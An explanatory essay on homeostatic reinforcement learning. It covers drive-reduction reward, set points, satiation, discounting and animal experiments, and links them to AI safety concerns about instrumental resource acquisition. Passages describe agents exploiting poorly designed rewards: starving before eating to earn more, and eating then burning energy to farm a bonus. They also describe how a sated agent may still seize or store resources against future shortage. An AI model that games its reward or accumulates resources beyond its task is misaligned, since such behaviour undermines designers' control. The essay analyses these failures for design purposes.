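# Homeostatic reinforcement learning as an engineered form of satiation

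## Set points, drives and satiation

Homeostatic reinforcement learning trains an agent (a simulated animal, a robot or a piece of software) by rewarding it for keeping internal quantities, such as stored energy, water or temperature, near an ideal level. The approach comes from theoretical neuroscience. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) used it to model how hunger and thirst shape what animals learn.

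Suppose a designer puts two simulated agents in a field where food grows. The first agent earns one point for every unit of food it eats, however much it has already eaten, so its best plan is to eat as much as it can for as long as it can. The second agent has an energy store, and the designer has set its ideal level at 100. This agent earns a point for every unit the store moves closer to 100 and loses a point for every unit it moves further away. When the store is at 70, a 10-unit meal earns 10 points. At 95, the same meal earns nothing because it takes the store to 105, which is just as far from the ideal. At 100, the agent loses 10 points by eating the meal, so the designer doesn't need to add a rule against overeating.

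### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in a *state*, meaning everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an *action*, moves to a new state, and receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over time.

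Later rewards usually count for less in that total. A reward's weight is multiplied by the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and one fifty steps away for about half of one per cent. With 0.99, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 60 per cent. The discount factor therefore largely determines how far ahead an agent benefits from planning, which matters a good deal for any agent that could store supplies.

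Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward each action in each state will lead to. After every action, the algorithm compares the estimate with the actual result and shifts it by a fraction of the difference, called the reward prediction error. Because the estimate includes later rewards, value spreads backwards from a reward to the actions that led to it. Walking to a field earns no reward by itself, but it gets a high estimate if the walk regularly ends in a meal.

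Unlike the state in the textbook case, a homeostatic agent's state includes the quantities it has to regulate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes the state as a combination of these internal quantities and the agent's external situation in the world. Being at an apple tree with an energy level of 40 is therefore a different state from being at the same tree with a level of 100, and a good policy can be to eat at 40 and walk past at 100.

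Homeostatic reinforcement learning also differs from standard reinforcement learning in where the reward comes from. In the standard version, the designer decides what to reward, and the theory doesn't address whether that choice makes sense. Keramati and Gutkin point out that this makes explanations of animal behavior circular, because animals are said to seek reward while reward is defined as whatever they seek. Keramati and Gutkin instead derive reward from physiological stability, which can be measured in a laboratory. This helps engineers less than biologists, since someone still has to choose which quantities an artificial agent regulates and at what levels.

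### Homeostasis and the set point

The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in the nineteenth century that a constant internal environment is the condition for a free and independent life. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that Bernard thought stability comes first and makes independence possible. The American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word *homeostasis* in 1926 and set out the idea at length in *The Wisdom of the Body* in 1932. He built the word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he meant a condition that varies within a range. The word has been somewhat ambiguous ever since. *How should we teach homeostasis?* (2026) traces this to Cannon's use of it for both the steady condition and the processes that produce it.

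The basic process is negative feedback, in which a departure from the desired condition triggers a response that reduces the departure. Billman's earliest example is a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria designed in the third century BC. The clock kept time only if water flowed out of its reservoir at a steady rate, which required a constant water level. When the level fell, a float on the surface sank and opened a valve, letting water in until the rising float shut the valve again. A modern flush toilet works in much the same way.

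The level at which the float closes the valve is a *set point*, the ideal value of a regulated quantity, so that both less and more are worse. Physiologists disagree about how many set points real bodies have. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points for blood levels of calcium or glucose* disputes two of the standard examples. Some theorists prefer the term "settling points", meaning stable levels where opposing processes balance, with no stored target. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically interchangeable, because one can always write a function whose lowest point is the settling point. The dispute hardly arises for a machine, because the designer writes the set point into the program.

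The *drive* is a number that is zero at the set point and grows with the distance from it. *Drive-reduction reward* is the drive before an event minus the drive after it. *Satiation* is the fall in the reward of a further unit, to zero or below, as the need for it is met. The meal in the field showed satiation when its reward fell from 10 points to zero and then to minus 10.

### Hull's theory and the objections to it

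The idea that reward is the reduction of a drive is much older than reinforcement learning. The American psychologist Clark Hull proposed it in 1943. In his theory, a biological need, such as a lack of food, produces an unpleasant state of arousal, called a drive, that makes the animal active. Whatever the animal does just before the drive falls becomes more likely when the same need returns. Drive reduction dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s, then lost influence, mostly because of experimental findings.

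How food enters the body strongly affects how rewarding it is, which should not happen if reward is only the reduction of a need. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) collects the evidence. In some studies, rats that could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs did not press at all, and in others they took in only about 30 per cent of their normal calories that way. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would go directly into the stomach, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Rats also pressed for a stomach infusion combined with a taste of saccharin when neither worked alone.

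Experiments that Keramati and Gutkin describe in detail show that water delivered straight to the stomach satiates animals without reinforcing the behaviour that produces it. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water by mouth. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and offered a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals switched to it quickly, then pecked less as they filled up. For the other group, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and these animals never learned to peck it. When the experimenters split the water between mouth and stomach, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

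Food delivered into the blood may not even stop an animal from eating. Berridge recounts an experiment in which dogs received their full daily calories through a vein and could also eat freely. They kept eating their usual amounts and soon became obese. Together with the water experiment, this suggests that consumption stops in response to a particular sensor, which can miss a real change in the body. But the two experiments differ in species, substance and route of delivery, so the comparison is only suggestive.

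Later work on mice has weakened the objection. *Learning of food preferences* describes experiments in which mice licked an empty spout when licking brought glucose or sucrose into the stomach. It also describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which mice pressed levers for sucrose delivered either by mouth or into the stomach. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice without sweet taste receptors still come to prefer sugar, through a pathway from the gut to the brain. So food can reward without being tasted. These findings only partly support Hull, though, because mice would not keep licking for fructose, which carries about as much energy as glucose. The gut seems to respond to certain substances, whereas a pure theory of need reduction would predict a response to energy itself.

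A second objection is that animals act before any deficit exists. They eat and drink ahead of need, and they shiver at a signal that predicts cold. Keramati and Gutkin's main example concerns alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Experimenters gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, always after the same cue. The animals' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop faded away over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the injection, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A theory that treats behaviour as a response to present discomfort cannot explain why an animal would leave its ideal temperature on purpose, or why people work for money, which relieves neither hunger nor thirst.

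Berridge gives most weight to a 1960s finding that rats would work to switch on an electric current delivered through electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. When the rats received the same current without working for it, they started eating or drinking. Drive theorists had expected a current that increased hunger to be a punishment, because they thought animals wanted to reduce their hunger. Many psychologists moved to incentive theories, in which hunger acts mainly by making food more attractive.

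Keramati and Gutkin answer some of these objections by adding learning. Money and advance warming can then gain value because they reliably lead to a later reduction in drive. To answer the stomach tube objection, they propose that the brain estimates the benefit of food and drink from taste and smell, so water delivered straight to the stomach has an estimated benefit of zero. The mouse experiments suggest that the estimate would also have to use signals from the gut.

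An engineer doesn't need to settle how far this repair rehabilitates Hull's theory of rat behavior, because a designer can simply program an artificial agent to find drive reduction rewarding. But the learning that lets an agent warm itself before the cold arrives, or value money, also gives it reasons to act when it currently lacks nothing.

### Machines with needs

Engineers and psychiatrists were building homeostatic machines within a few years of Hull's book. William Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, completed his *homeostat* in March 1948. It consisted of four connected units made from Royal Air Force bomb-control gear, each with a pivoting magnet on top whose position influenced the other three. If someone pushed a magnet aside, the units acted to return it to the centre. If a magnet stayed out of range under the existing settings, a switch changed that unit's settings at random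 until it found a combination that held steady. The homeostat thus reached stability by trial and error, without a reward signal or forecast. It did nothing when left alone, and the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed.

Walter's own "tortoises", small wheeled robots that he began building in the same year, had something closer to hunger. With a charged battery, a tortoise drove towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. As the battery ran down, bright light stopped repelling it, and the robot headed for a lamp in its hutch, where it could recharge. Once it had recharged, the lamp repelled it again and it left. The robot's response to the same lamp therefore depended on its charge, but Walter had wired the responses in, so the tortoise did not have to learn them.

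Roboticists have repeatedly returned to the idea. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* (2018) draws on Hull's account of why behaviour occurs. Yoshida and colleagues think homeostatic reward could let robots learn to meet several needs at once without a reward system outside their bodies.

### Why AI safety writers took it up

People who worry about the safety of advanced AI became interested in satiation for a different reason. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including resources. (He used "drive" for a tendency that appears unless a designer counteracts it, which is not the sense defined above.) Almost any goal takes energy, materials, computing power or money to achieve, and having more of these usually lets a system achieve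 the goal more fully or more surely. A system that compares plans by their results will therefore tend to favour plans that gather resources, even if its designers never mentioned them. Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example. Resources, security and staying in operation are in this sense *instrumental goals*, sought because they help with other goals.

Satiation seems to limit an agent's incentive to acquire resources, and some writers now propose giving AI systems bounded drives for that reason. If an agent wants its energy at 100 rather than as high as possible, resources that would push the level to 200 would make it worse off, so it doesn't need ever more resources to satisfy its drive more fully. It is harder to dismiss the argument that extra resources would make satisfaction more certain, because the agent presumably also wants its energy at 100 next month, and stored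 resources help with that.

*Consumption* and *acquisition* therefore need separate treatment. An agent consumes a resource by taking it in, which changes the agent's internal state. It acquires resources when it gains control of them outside its body or beyond its present need. For example, a full squirrel stops eating but keeps burying nuts.

When the second agent in the field has its store at exactly 100, it loses points by eating. Fencing off the field or driving a rival away would reduce its energy only by the effort spent, so the immediate reward is slightly negative at worst, and any benefit would come from later meals. If a shortage is fifty steps away, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has almost no reason to prepare for it, while an agent with the same set point and reward function but a discount factor of 0.99 may have a strong one.

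Once a homeostatic agent's needs are met, does it stop consuming, and does it also stop acquiring resources, security and influence? An experimenter can largely answer the first question by offering food to a fed agent and seeing whether it refuses. To answer the second, the experimenter has to give the fed agent access to something it could store, seize or defend.

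## Reward defined as the reduction of a drive

Whether a fed agent keeps eating or starts storing food depends on how its reward is defined. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), gave the formula that most later work builds on, and developed it further in their 2014 article. By their account, Hugues Bersini had already punished an agent in 1994 whenever an internal variable left a safe zone, and George Konidaris and Andrew Barto had used differences in drive as reward in 2006. Keramati and Gutkin added an explicit formula for the drive and a proof of what an agent maximising this reward will do.

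### From deviation to reward

Call the distance of each regulated quantity from its set point its deviation, and write x₁ for the deviation in energy, x₂ for the deviation in water, and so on. Keramati and Gutkin raise each deviation to a power n, add up the results, and take the m-th root of the sum:

D = (x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

As before, the reward for an event is the fall in D.

For an agent with only one need, the formula reduces to x raised to the power n/m, where x is the deviation from the set point, so only the ratio of the exponents matters. A ratio of 2 gives the squared deviation, which keeps the arithmetic simple. If the set point is 10 and the agent's energy is at 4, the deviation is 6 and the drive is 36. A meal of 3 units raises the energy to 7 and lowers the drive to 9, so the reward is 27. A second meal of the same size brings the agent to its set point, for a reward of 9.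 A third takes it to 13, for a reward of -9. Satiation therefore sets in gradually with a squared drive, whereas a drive equal to the plain distance, as it was for the agent in the field, gives the same reward for every unit of food up to the set point and an equal penalty for every unit beyond it.

Including the internal quantities in the agent's state makes the learning problem much larger. An agent with two needs, 100 possible levels of each and 100 possible locations has a million combinations to learn about. Keramati and Gutkin thought in 2011 that this would make learning practically impossible for an algorithm that treats every combination separately, and suggested methods that generalise between similar ones. Later researchers have mostly used neural networks to generalise in this way.

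An agent that stores only a value for each action, without a model of what the action brings, also has difficulty when its needs change suddenly. The two authors suggest a crude correction that multiplies every stored value by the new drive divided by the old one. An agent that learned at a drive of 9 and now has a drive of 36 would value all its habits four times as highly, including habits that bring it water when it lacks food. The correction is exact only if all the deviations have grown in the same proportion.

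### Four properties and the exponents behind them

Keramati and Gutkin wanted a reward that varies with need as it seems to in animals. They show that their reward has four properties of this kind when n > m > 1, provided the agent stays below its set points.

Larger doses give more reward. From a level of 4 in the example, one unit of food gives 11 points, three units give 27 and six units give 36. Similarly, in experiments where rats must press a lever more times for each successive reward, they keep going for longer when the rewards are bigger.

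Deprivation also raises the reward. The same three-unit meal gave 27 points at a deviation of 6 and only 9 at a deviation of 3. In an agent with a single need, deprivation has this effect only if n is greater than m. If the two are equal, the drive is the plain distance again, and a starving agent gets no more reward from a mouthful than a slightly hungry one.

An unmet need lowers the reward for meeting an unrelated one. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is still the squared deviation when there is only one need. If an agent is 6 units short of food but has all the water it wants, a three-unit meal gives a reward of 27. If it is also 6 units short of water, the drive falls only from about 50.9 to 37.1, and the reward is about 14. The root causes this effect. With m = 1, the needs are added together without a root, and thirst doesn't change the value of food. The two authors mention two parallels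 in animals: hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

The fourth property is risk aversion. Three units for certain earn 27 points, while a coin toss between six units and nothing earns 18 on average. In a simulation, an agent could move between two compartments. Both supplied as much energy on average as it used, but one was riskier. The agent learned to prefer the safer one, because rare large deviations reduced its reward more than frequent small ones. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin warned against extending these properties to money or social rewards, which don't seem to have a regulatory system of their own. An agent that is cautious about food might therefore not be cautious about other resources, unless its designer gives it a drive for them too.

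The conditions on the exponents differ between published versions, so anyone who implements the model should check them. The 2011 paper uses the same formula but gives the condition as m > n > 2. For a single need, this reverses the effect of deprivation: with m = 4 and n = 3, the three-unit meal gives a reward of about 1.6 at a deviation of 6 and about 2.3 at a deviation of 3. The 2014 article corrects the condition but wrongly gives m = n = 1 as the case of Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which requires both to be 2. It also prints the inequality for competing needs with the wrong sign. Yoshida and colleagues swap the letters, so their condition m > n > 1 is equivalent to the 2014 one.

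Other papers define the drive differently. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, uses Euclidean distance. Under this definition, thirst lowers the reward for food, but an agent with only one need gets no more reward from a meal when it is hungrier. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) requires only that the drive function is never negative. Two homeostatic agents can therefore differ considerably in how urgently they treat a large deficit.

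### Why collecting reward and staying near the set point are the same goal

The central result concerns the policy that collects the most discounted reward. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it is also the policy with the smallest discounted sum of future drives. Write D₀ for the drive now, D₁ for the drive after one step, and γ for the discount factor. The discounted total reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call the return, is

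(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ is subtracted in full and then added back after multiplication by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its present condition. As long as γ is less than 1, it can raise the return only by reducing the bracketed term, which is the discounted sum of future drives.

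The published proof covers paths that end at the set point, where the final drive is zero. It extends to an agent that runs indefinitely if the drive has an upper limit, because the term left over at the end then shrinks towards zero. If an episode instead stops after a fixed number of steps, no later step offsets the final drive, so it counts 1/(1 − γ) times as heavily as it otherwise would, or ten times at γ = 0.9. An agent trained in short episodes could therefore learn to put too much weight on being well fed at the end.

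The formula also caps the return at D₀, the agent's present drive, because drives are never negative. A starving agent has a lot to gain, but an agent at its set point can get at most zero from then on, and only if it never leaves. No amount of food, money or influence can raise the total further, whereas an agent with an open-ended objective has no such cap. The weights in the formula add up to one, so the return is the present drive minus a weighted average of future drives. A fed agent can therefore still lose return through later shortages, and anything that prevents them raises its return.

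A referee of Keramati and Gutkin's article objected that they had assumed much of what they claimed to prove. Given their definitions of drive and reward, it isn't surprising that reward-seeking keeps the agent near the set point. I think the objection is fair when applied to animals, since the proof gives no evidence that brains compute reward this way.

An engineer can use the same circularity, because the result holds by construction for any drive function they pick. But the result describes the best possible policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. It also assumes that the agent estimates the effect of food correctly, and it no longer holds if the designer adds another reward, such as a bonus for tasty food.

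### Why the agent has to discount

The result fails when γ is exactly 1. For example, if drive is the square of the deviation, two agents can each go from a deviation of 6 to the set point in two steps. One goes straight there through 3, and the other first lets its deviation grow to 9.

| Deviations | Drives | Rewards | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 36, 9, 0 | 27, 9 | 35.1 | 36 |
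| 6, 9, 0 | 36, 81, 0 | −45, 81 | 27.9 | 36 |

Without discounting, the second agent recovers its early loss in full, and the two routes earn the same because only the starting point and the end point matter. With discounting, the loss weighs more than the recovery because it comes first. The direct route therefore earns more for any γ below 1, although the gap narrows from 7.2 points at 0.9 to 0.72 at 0.99. Keramati and Gutkin draw the testable prediction that if an animal is due to receive one thing that brings it closer to its set point and another that pushes it away, it should take the helpful one first.

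Keramati and Gutkin also offered the result as a reason why animals discount the future at all. A referee replied that their argument solved a problem created only by their own formalism, and that growing uncertainty about the future explains discounting better. The arithmetic supports the referee. If the reward at each step is minus the current drive, the direct route scores −9 and the detour −81 without discounting. Discounting is necessary only because the reward is based on changes in the drive. In their reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

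The same referee pointed out that some detours are irreversible. A body that reaches 45°C does not recover, so no later reward can offset the damage. In response, the two authors added simulations of agents that knew nothing at the start and could raise or lower their internal state by one unit at a time. An agent that began at a deviation of 30 never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Each step away from the set point brought an immediate penalty, so the agent usually turned back before it had gone far. Among 100,000 such agents, however, the largest deviation was 61, which would be fatal to a body that dies at 50. This protection also depends on the steps being small, so it does not extend to a single action that kills the agent.

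### Drive reduction as a form of reward shaping

Designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent learns slowly if it gets feedback only when it finishes a task. But the agent can sometimes collect these rewards without doing the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds a reward for each move equal to the discount factor γ times the new state's potential, minus the old state's potential. The paper also shows that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of addition preserves the best policy in every environment.

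Drive-reduction reward nearly has this form. Let the potential be the negative of the drive, so that the set point has the highest potential, and write D′ for the drive after a step. The safe shaping reward is then D − γD′, and drive-reduction reward splits into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part is pure shaping and does not change the best policy. The rest is a penalty proportional to the drive after each step. A homeostatic agent therefore has the same best policy as an agent that only loses points for being hungry, but it gets clearer feedback because a useful meal immediately earns a positive reward. When γ is 1, the penalty disappears and only the shaping is left, which is why the undiscounted agent was indifferent between the two routes. Yoshida and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Yoshida and coauthors with relating homeostatic reward to shaping.

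If two rewards have the same best policy, the better choice is the one agents learn from more effectively. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared reward definitions from earlier homeostatic studies on an agent that had to learn continuous control of its own movements. The difference in drive performed best. This result fits the shaping account, but it comes from a single comparison.

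### Why hunger times amount is a different reward

A simpler rule, some version of which appears in several earlier models of motivation, multiplies the amount of food by the agent's hunger. Keramati and Gutkin show that for small bites this gives almost the same reward as drive reduction. With a squared drive and a deviation of 6, a bite of 0.1 units earns 1.19 points by drive reduction, and twice the hunger times the amount gives 1.2. The rewards differ widely for large meals. A single meal of 12 units would carry the agent from 6 below its set point to 6 above, which earns nothing by drive reduction but 144 points by the multiplied version. Under the simpler rule, an agent that starts a meal hungry can always gain by taking a bigger portion.

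A more serious flaw is that the agent isn't penalized for growing hungry, so it earns the most by starving itself before it eats. Suppose hunger rises by 1 each step, and the agent's reward is its hunger times the amount it eats. If it eats 1 unit every step, it earns 1 point a step. If it waits five steps and then eats 5 units, it earns 25 points, or 5 a step. If it waits ten steps and eats 10 units, it earns 10 a step. Discounting limits the waiting but doesn't eliminate it. At γ = 0.9, the best regular schedule is to eat every fifteenth step.

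Rewarding drive reduction removes the gain from waiting to eat, because the agent loses points as its hunger rises. With a squared drive, an agent that waits five steps loses 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points, then regains all 25 when it eats. Eating steadily also nets zero. With discounting, the agent that waits is worse off because its losses come before the reward for eating. At γ = 0.9, it loses about 2.4 points per cycle of waiting and eating, discounted to the start of the cycle.

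The remedy works only if the designer computes the reward at every step, including steps on which the agent does nothing. If the designer applies the drive-reduction formula only to meals, the flaw returns. The patient agent's meal would again earn 25 points every five steps, while the steady eater would earn 1 point a step. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential, and this flaw has the same structure. The agent goes from fed to hungry and back to fed, and ends up with more points than it started with. If the reward is the difference in drive at every step, the points over that loop sum to zero before discounting.

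### Bodies that change by themselves

In the original model, an agent's internal state stays fixed unless it acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that such an agent needs to reach its set point only once and can do nothing from then on. They also point out that its discounting depends on the number of actions, not the time between them. Their version runs in continuous time, and the agent's body uses up its supplies and tires even when the agent does nothing.

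The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. A hungry agent that is eating has a positive reward, and an idle agent below its set point has a slightly negative one as its stores run down. The equivalence survives almost unchanged. Using integration by parts, Laurencon and colleagues show that

return = present drive + ln(γ) × discounted future drive

where the last term adds up the drive over all future time. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the agent again maximises its return by keeping future drives low. At γ = 0.9 the logarithm is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the step-by-step version. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) restates the same result.

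As a proof of concept, they tested the theory on a simulated agent in a closed two-dimensional space with several fixed sources of food and other resources. The agent began without knowing how its body worked or where anything was. After training, it rated places near a resource more highly when it was short of that resource, so it had learned both what it needed and where to find it. The resources never ran out and no other agent competed for them, so the agent had little reason to gather more than it could use.

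### Surprise and active inference

Another theory of self-regulation does not use reward. According to the free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to avoid surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability of being in a given state. A fish out of water, for example, is in a very improbable and therefore surprising state. *Active inference* is the part of the theory that deals with action, in which an organism brings about the states it expects to be in.

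Keramati and Gutkin argue that their drive, D, and this kind of surprise are equivalent. They assume that the probability of an internal state is proportional to e raised to the power −D, which makes the set point the most probable state. With a squared drive, a deviation of 1 is about 37 per cent as probable as the set point, and a deviation of 2 is about 2 per cent as probable. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability, which equals the drive plus a constant, so an agent that minimises one also minimises the other.

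One can turn almost any drive function into probabilities this way, so the translation doesn't show that the two theories make the same predictions. In the free-energy approach, the organism chooses actions by approximate statistical inference, while a homeostatic agent learns from rewards and has the strengths and weaknesses of its learning algorithm. A referee who wrote as the originator of the free-energy principle told Keramati and Gutkin that predictive coding, a theory of how the brain corrects its own predictions, could explain the same experiments. He also objected that the two exponents and the discount factor were arbitrary, which weakened the claim that the model describes how a rational animal should behave.

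The source of the probabilities matters more for an artificial agent. Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* describes SMiRL, a reinforcement learning method whose objective is low surprise, and gives the example of an agent that could shield itself from random weather by building a house. If a designer fixes the probabilities in advance, they are in effect a set point. If the agent estimates them from its own experience, its ideal state becomes whatever it has grown used to, and an agent that has long had large reserves would treat a return to modest ones as a deviation to correct.

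## When consumption stops and when it does not

Drive-reduction reward is negative when an agent eats past its set point, but the agent still has to learn this from experience. Keramati and Gutkin checked that it can by simulating an experiment, published by the ethologist David McFarland in 1969, in which thirsty animals pecked keys for water.

### A simulated drinker

As in McFarland's test, a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group of simulated agents and straight to the stomach for the other. Each agent kept a running estimate, based only on taste, of how much water a peck would bring, and calculated the reward from that estimate and its current thirst.

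When the water went to the mouth, the agents' estimate for the yellow key rose over the first few pecks, and they pecked faster. As their water level neared the set point, the expected fall in drive shrank, so they slowed down and stopped. Keramati and Gutkin point out that ordinary reinforcement learning models explain only the speeding up, which came from learning, and classical models of homeostasis explain only the slowing down, which came from satiation. When the water went to the stomach, the estimate stayed at zero, and the agents stopped pecking while still thirsty.

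In a second simulation, every peck brought one unit of water, either all by mouth or half by mouth and half by tube. Agents on the mixed supply learned to expect only half a unit, so they pecked more slowly. Both groups stopped after the same total amount of water, because all of it raised their internal level whether or not they tasted it. The model therefore predicts that an animal reaches satiation sooner if it tastes more of the water it receives.

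Keramati and Gutkin also predict what happens when portions suddenly shrink. Suppose a lever gives 1 gram of food per press for an hour and 0.125 grams after that. Their agent waits for its usual interval, gets a surprisingly small portion, and presses several times in quick succession until it reaches the set point. It then settles into a steady rate, slower than this burst but faster than before the change. A controller that only reacts when the level drops below the set point would move straight to this new steady rate.

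Learning can also delay stopping. In *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022), a simulated mouse chose between drinking saltwater and doing nothing. Its sodium level started at 0, with a set point of 50. After about 20 trials it drank at nearly every opportunity. It passed the set point at around trial 80 and stopped only after several drinks had brought negative rewards. By about trial 140, natural losses had brought the level back below 50, and drinking resumed. This agent stored a single value for drinking, whatever its sodium level, so it had to relearn each time that drinking had become harmful. An agent that includes the level in its state could learn to stop on time. Satiation is temporary for both agents because the body keeps using up what it has stored.

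### Salt appetite in animals

Salt provides some of the best evidence that reward in real animals depends on need. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, rats find salt very unpleasant when their sodium is in balance and very attractive when they are depleted, even if they have never been short of sodium before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adds that a sound or a sour taste that the animal has learned to associate with salt changes from negative to positive in the same way.

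These immediate reversals are hard to explain with a model that stores values and updates them slowly, and Uchida and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own model. The reversals are easier to explain if the animal predicts the outcome of an action and values that outcome according to its current need. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their agent that does this.

The dopamine response to salt also depends on whether the animal needs sodium. Many neuroscientists think dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries the reward prediction error. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, found that sodium deficiency changed how rats' dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*,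 compared earlier recordings with a homeostatic agent. In the recordings, salt solution in the mouth triggered dopamine release in sodium-depleted rats, and the first five of ten infusions triggered more than the last five. It triggered none in rats with enough sodium.

Duriez and colleagues fitted their agent to the rats' drinking choices and found that its prediction errors shrank over the ten infusions about as much as the dopamine response did. The decline alone is weak evidence for satiation, because prediction errors also shrink as a reward becomes expected, and the recordings came from only five rats. The absence of a dopamine response in rats that needed no salt is stronger evidence.

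What makes animals stop drinking is less clear. In an experiment that Uchida and colleagues tried to reproduce in simulation, depleted mice that received saltwater directly into the stomach drank as much as untreated mice, whereas a salty taste in the mouth reduced their drinking. In McFarland's animals, by contrast, water from either route contributed to satiation. Uchida and colleagues obtained the salt result by starting the infused agents halfway to the set point, but these agents should drink less than the others once both groups have had time to fill up. Taste may contribute more to short-term satiation for salt than the model allows.

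Part of what limits consumption may also lie outside the reward. Mice drink more saltwater when experimenters switch off a group of neurons in the brain stem. Uchida and colleagues reproduced this by modeling the neurons' effect as a constant subtracted from the value of drinking saltwater, which affected the agent's choices but not its learning. An engineer who copies only the drive may therefore omit part of what makes an animal stop consuming.

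### A bonus for tasty food

People and animals often eat tasty food beyond their needs. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for each tasty item, regardless of hunger. Suppose the drive is the squared deviation, the agent is x units below its set point, and each item contains K units. The reward for eating one is

x² − (x − K)² + T = 2K(x − K/2 + T/(2K))

Without the bonus, this is positive as long as x is more than K/2, which means that the item leaves the agent closer to the set point than before. With the bonus, the agent goes on for another T/(2K) units. At each decision to eat, it behaves as if its set point were higher by that amount. (The published derivation calls this the case m/n = 1, but its algebra uses a squared drive, for which n/m is 2.)

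If the agent from the previous section, with a set point of 10, a level of 4 and meals of 3 units, also receives a bonus of 18 points per meal, its first two meals earn 45 and 27 points. The third takes it past its set point to 13, which loses 9 points but earns the bonus, for a net gain of 9. A fourth would lose 27 points and earn only 18, so the agent stops at 13, 3 units above its set point. The formula gives the same shift, 18/(2 × 3) = 3.

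In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents started 50 units below the set point. Those given normal food settled at the set point, while those given tasty food of equal energy content ate more in total and settled above it. When both foods were available, the agents preferred the tasty one and again settled above the set point.

Portion size matters because the agent gets the bonus for each item. If the 18 points came with every 1-unit snack, the shift would be 9 units instead of 3, and the agent would eat until it reached 19. A designer can avoid this by making the bonus proportional to the amount of food, so that the shift no longer depends on how the food is divided.

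A stable level also doesn't guarantee limited consumption. The bonus applies only when the agent eats, so on other steps the original set point still applies. Suppose the agent eats from 10 to 13, for a net 9 points. It then burns off 3 units by running, which earns another 9 because it brings the level back to 10. Each round earns 18 points before discounting. An agent that can get rid of energy on purpose could therefore keep eating indefinitely without its level ever going above 13.

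A bonus for eating either shifts the point of satiation or abolishes satiation, depending on how fast the penalty for overeating grows. If the drive equals the distance from the set point, every 3-unit meal beyond it brings a penalty of 3 points, however overfed the agent is. An agent at its set point therefore won't eat for a bonus of 2 per meal, but with a bonus of 4 it never stops. If the drive is the square of that distance, each further meal brings a larger penalty than the last, so the penalty eventually exceeds any fixed bonus.

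Drives between these two cases can be misleading. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* that many homeostatic models use exponents of n = 4 and m = 3. For an agent with one need, this raises the deviation to the power 4/3, so the penalty for each further unit still grows, but slowly. The table shows how far past its set point an agent would eat if it took very small bites and earned a bonus for each unit of food.

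| Bonus per unit | Drive = distance | Drive = distance^(4/3) | Drive = distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | never stops | 3.4 | 1 |
| 4 | never stops | 27 | 2 |
| 8 | never stops | 216 | 4 |

Doubling the bonus doubles the overshoot if the drive is squared, and multiplies it by eight if the exponent is 4/3. An upper limit on the drive is even worse, because once the drive reaches it, eating more adds no penalty and even a tiny bonus keeps the agent eating.

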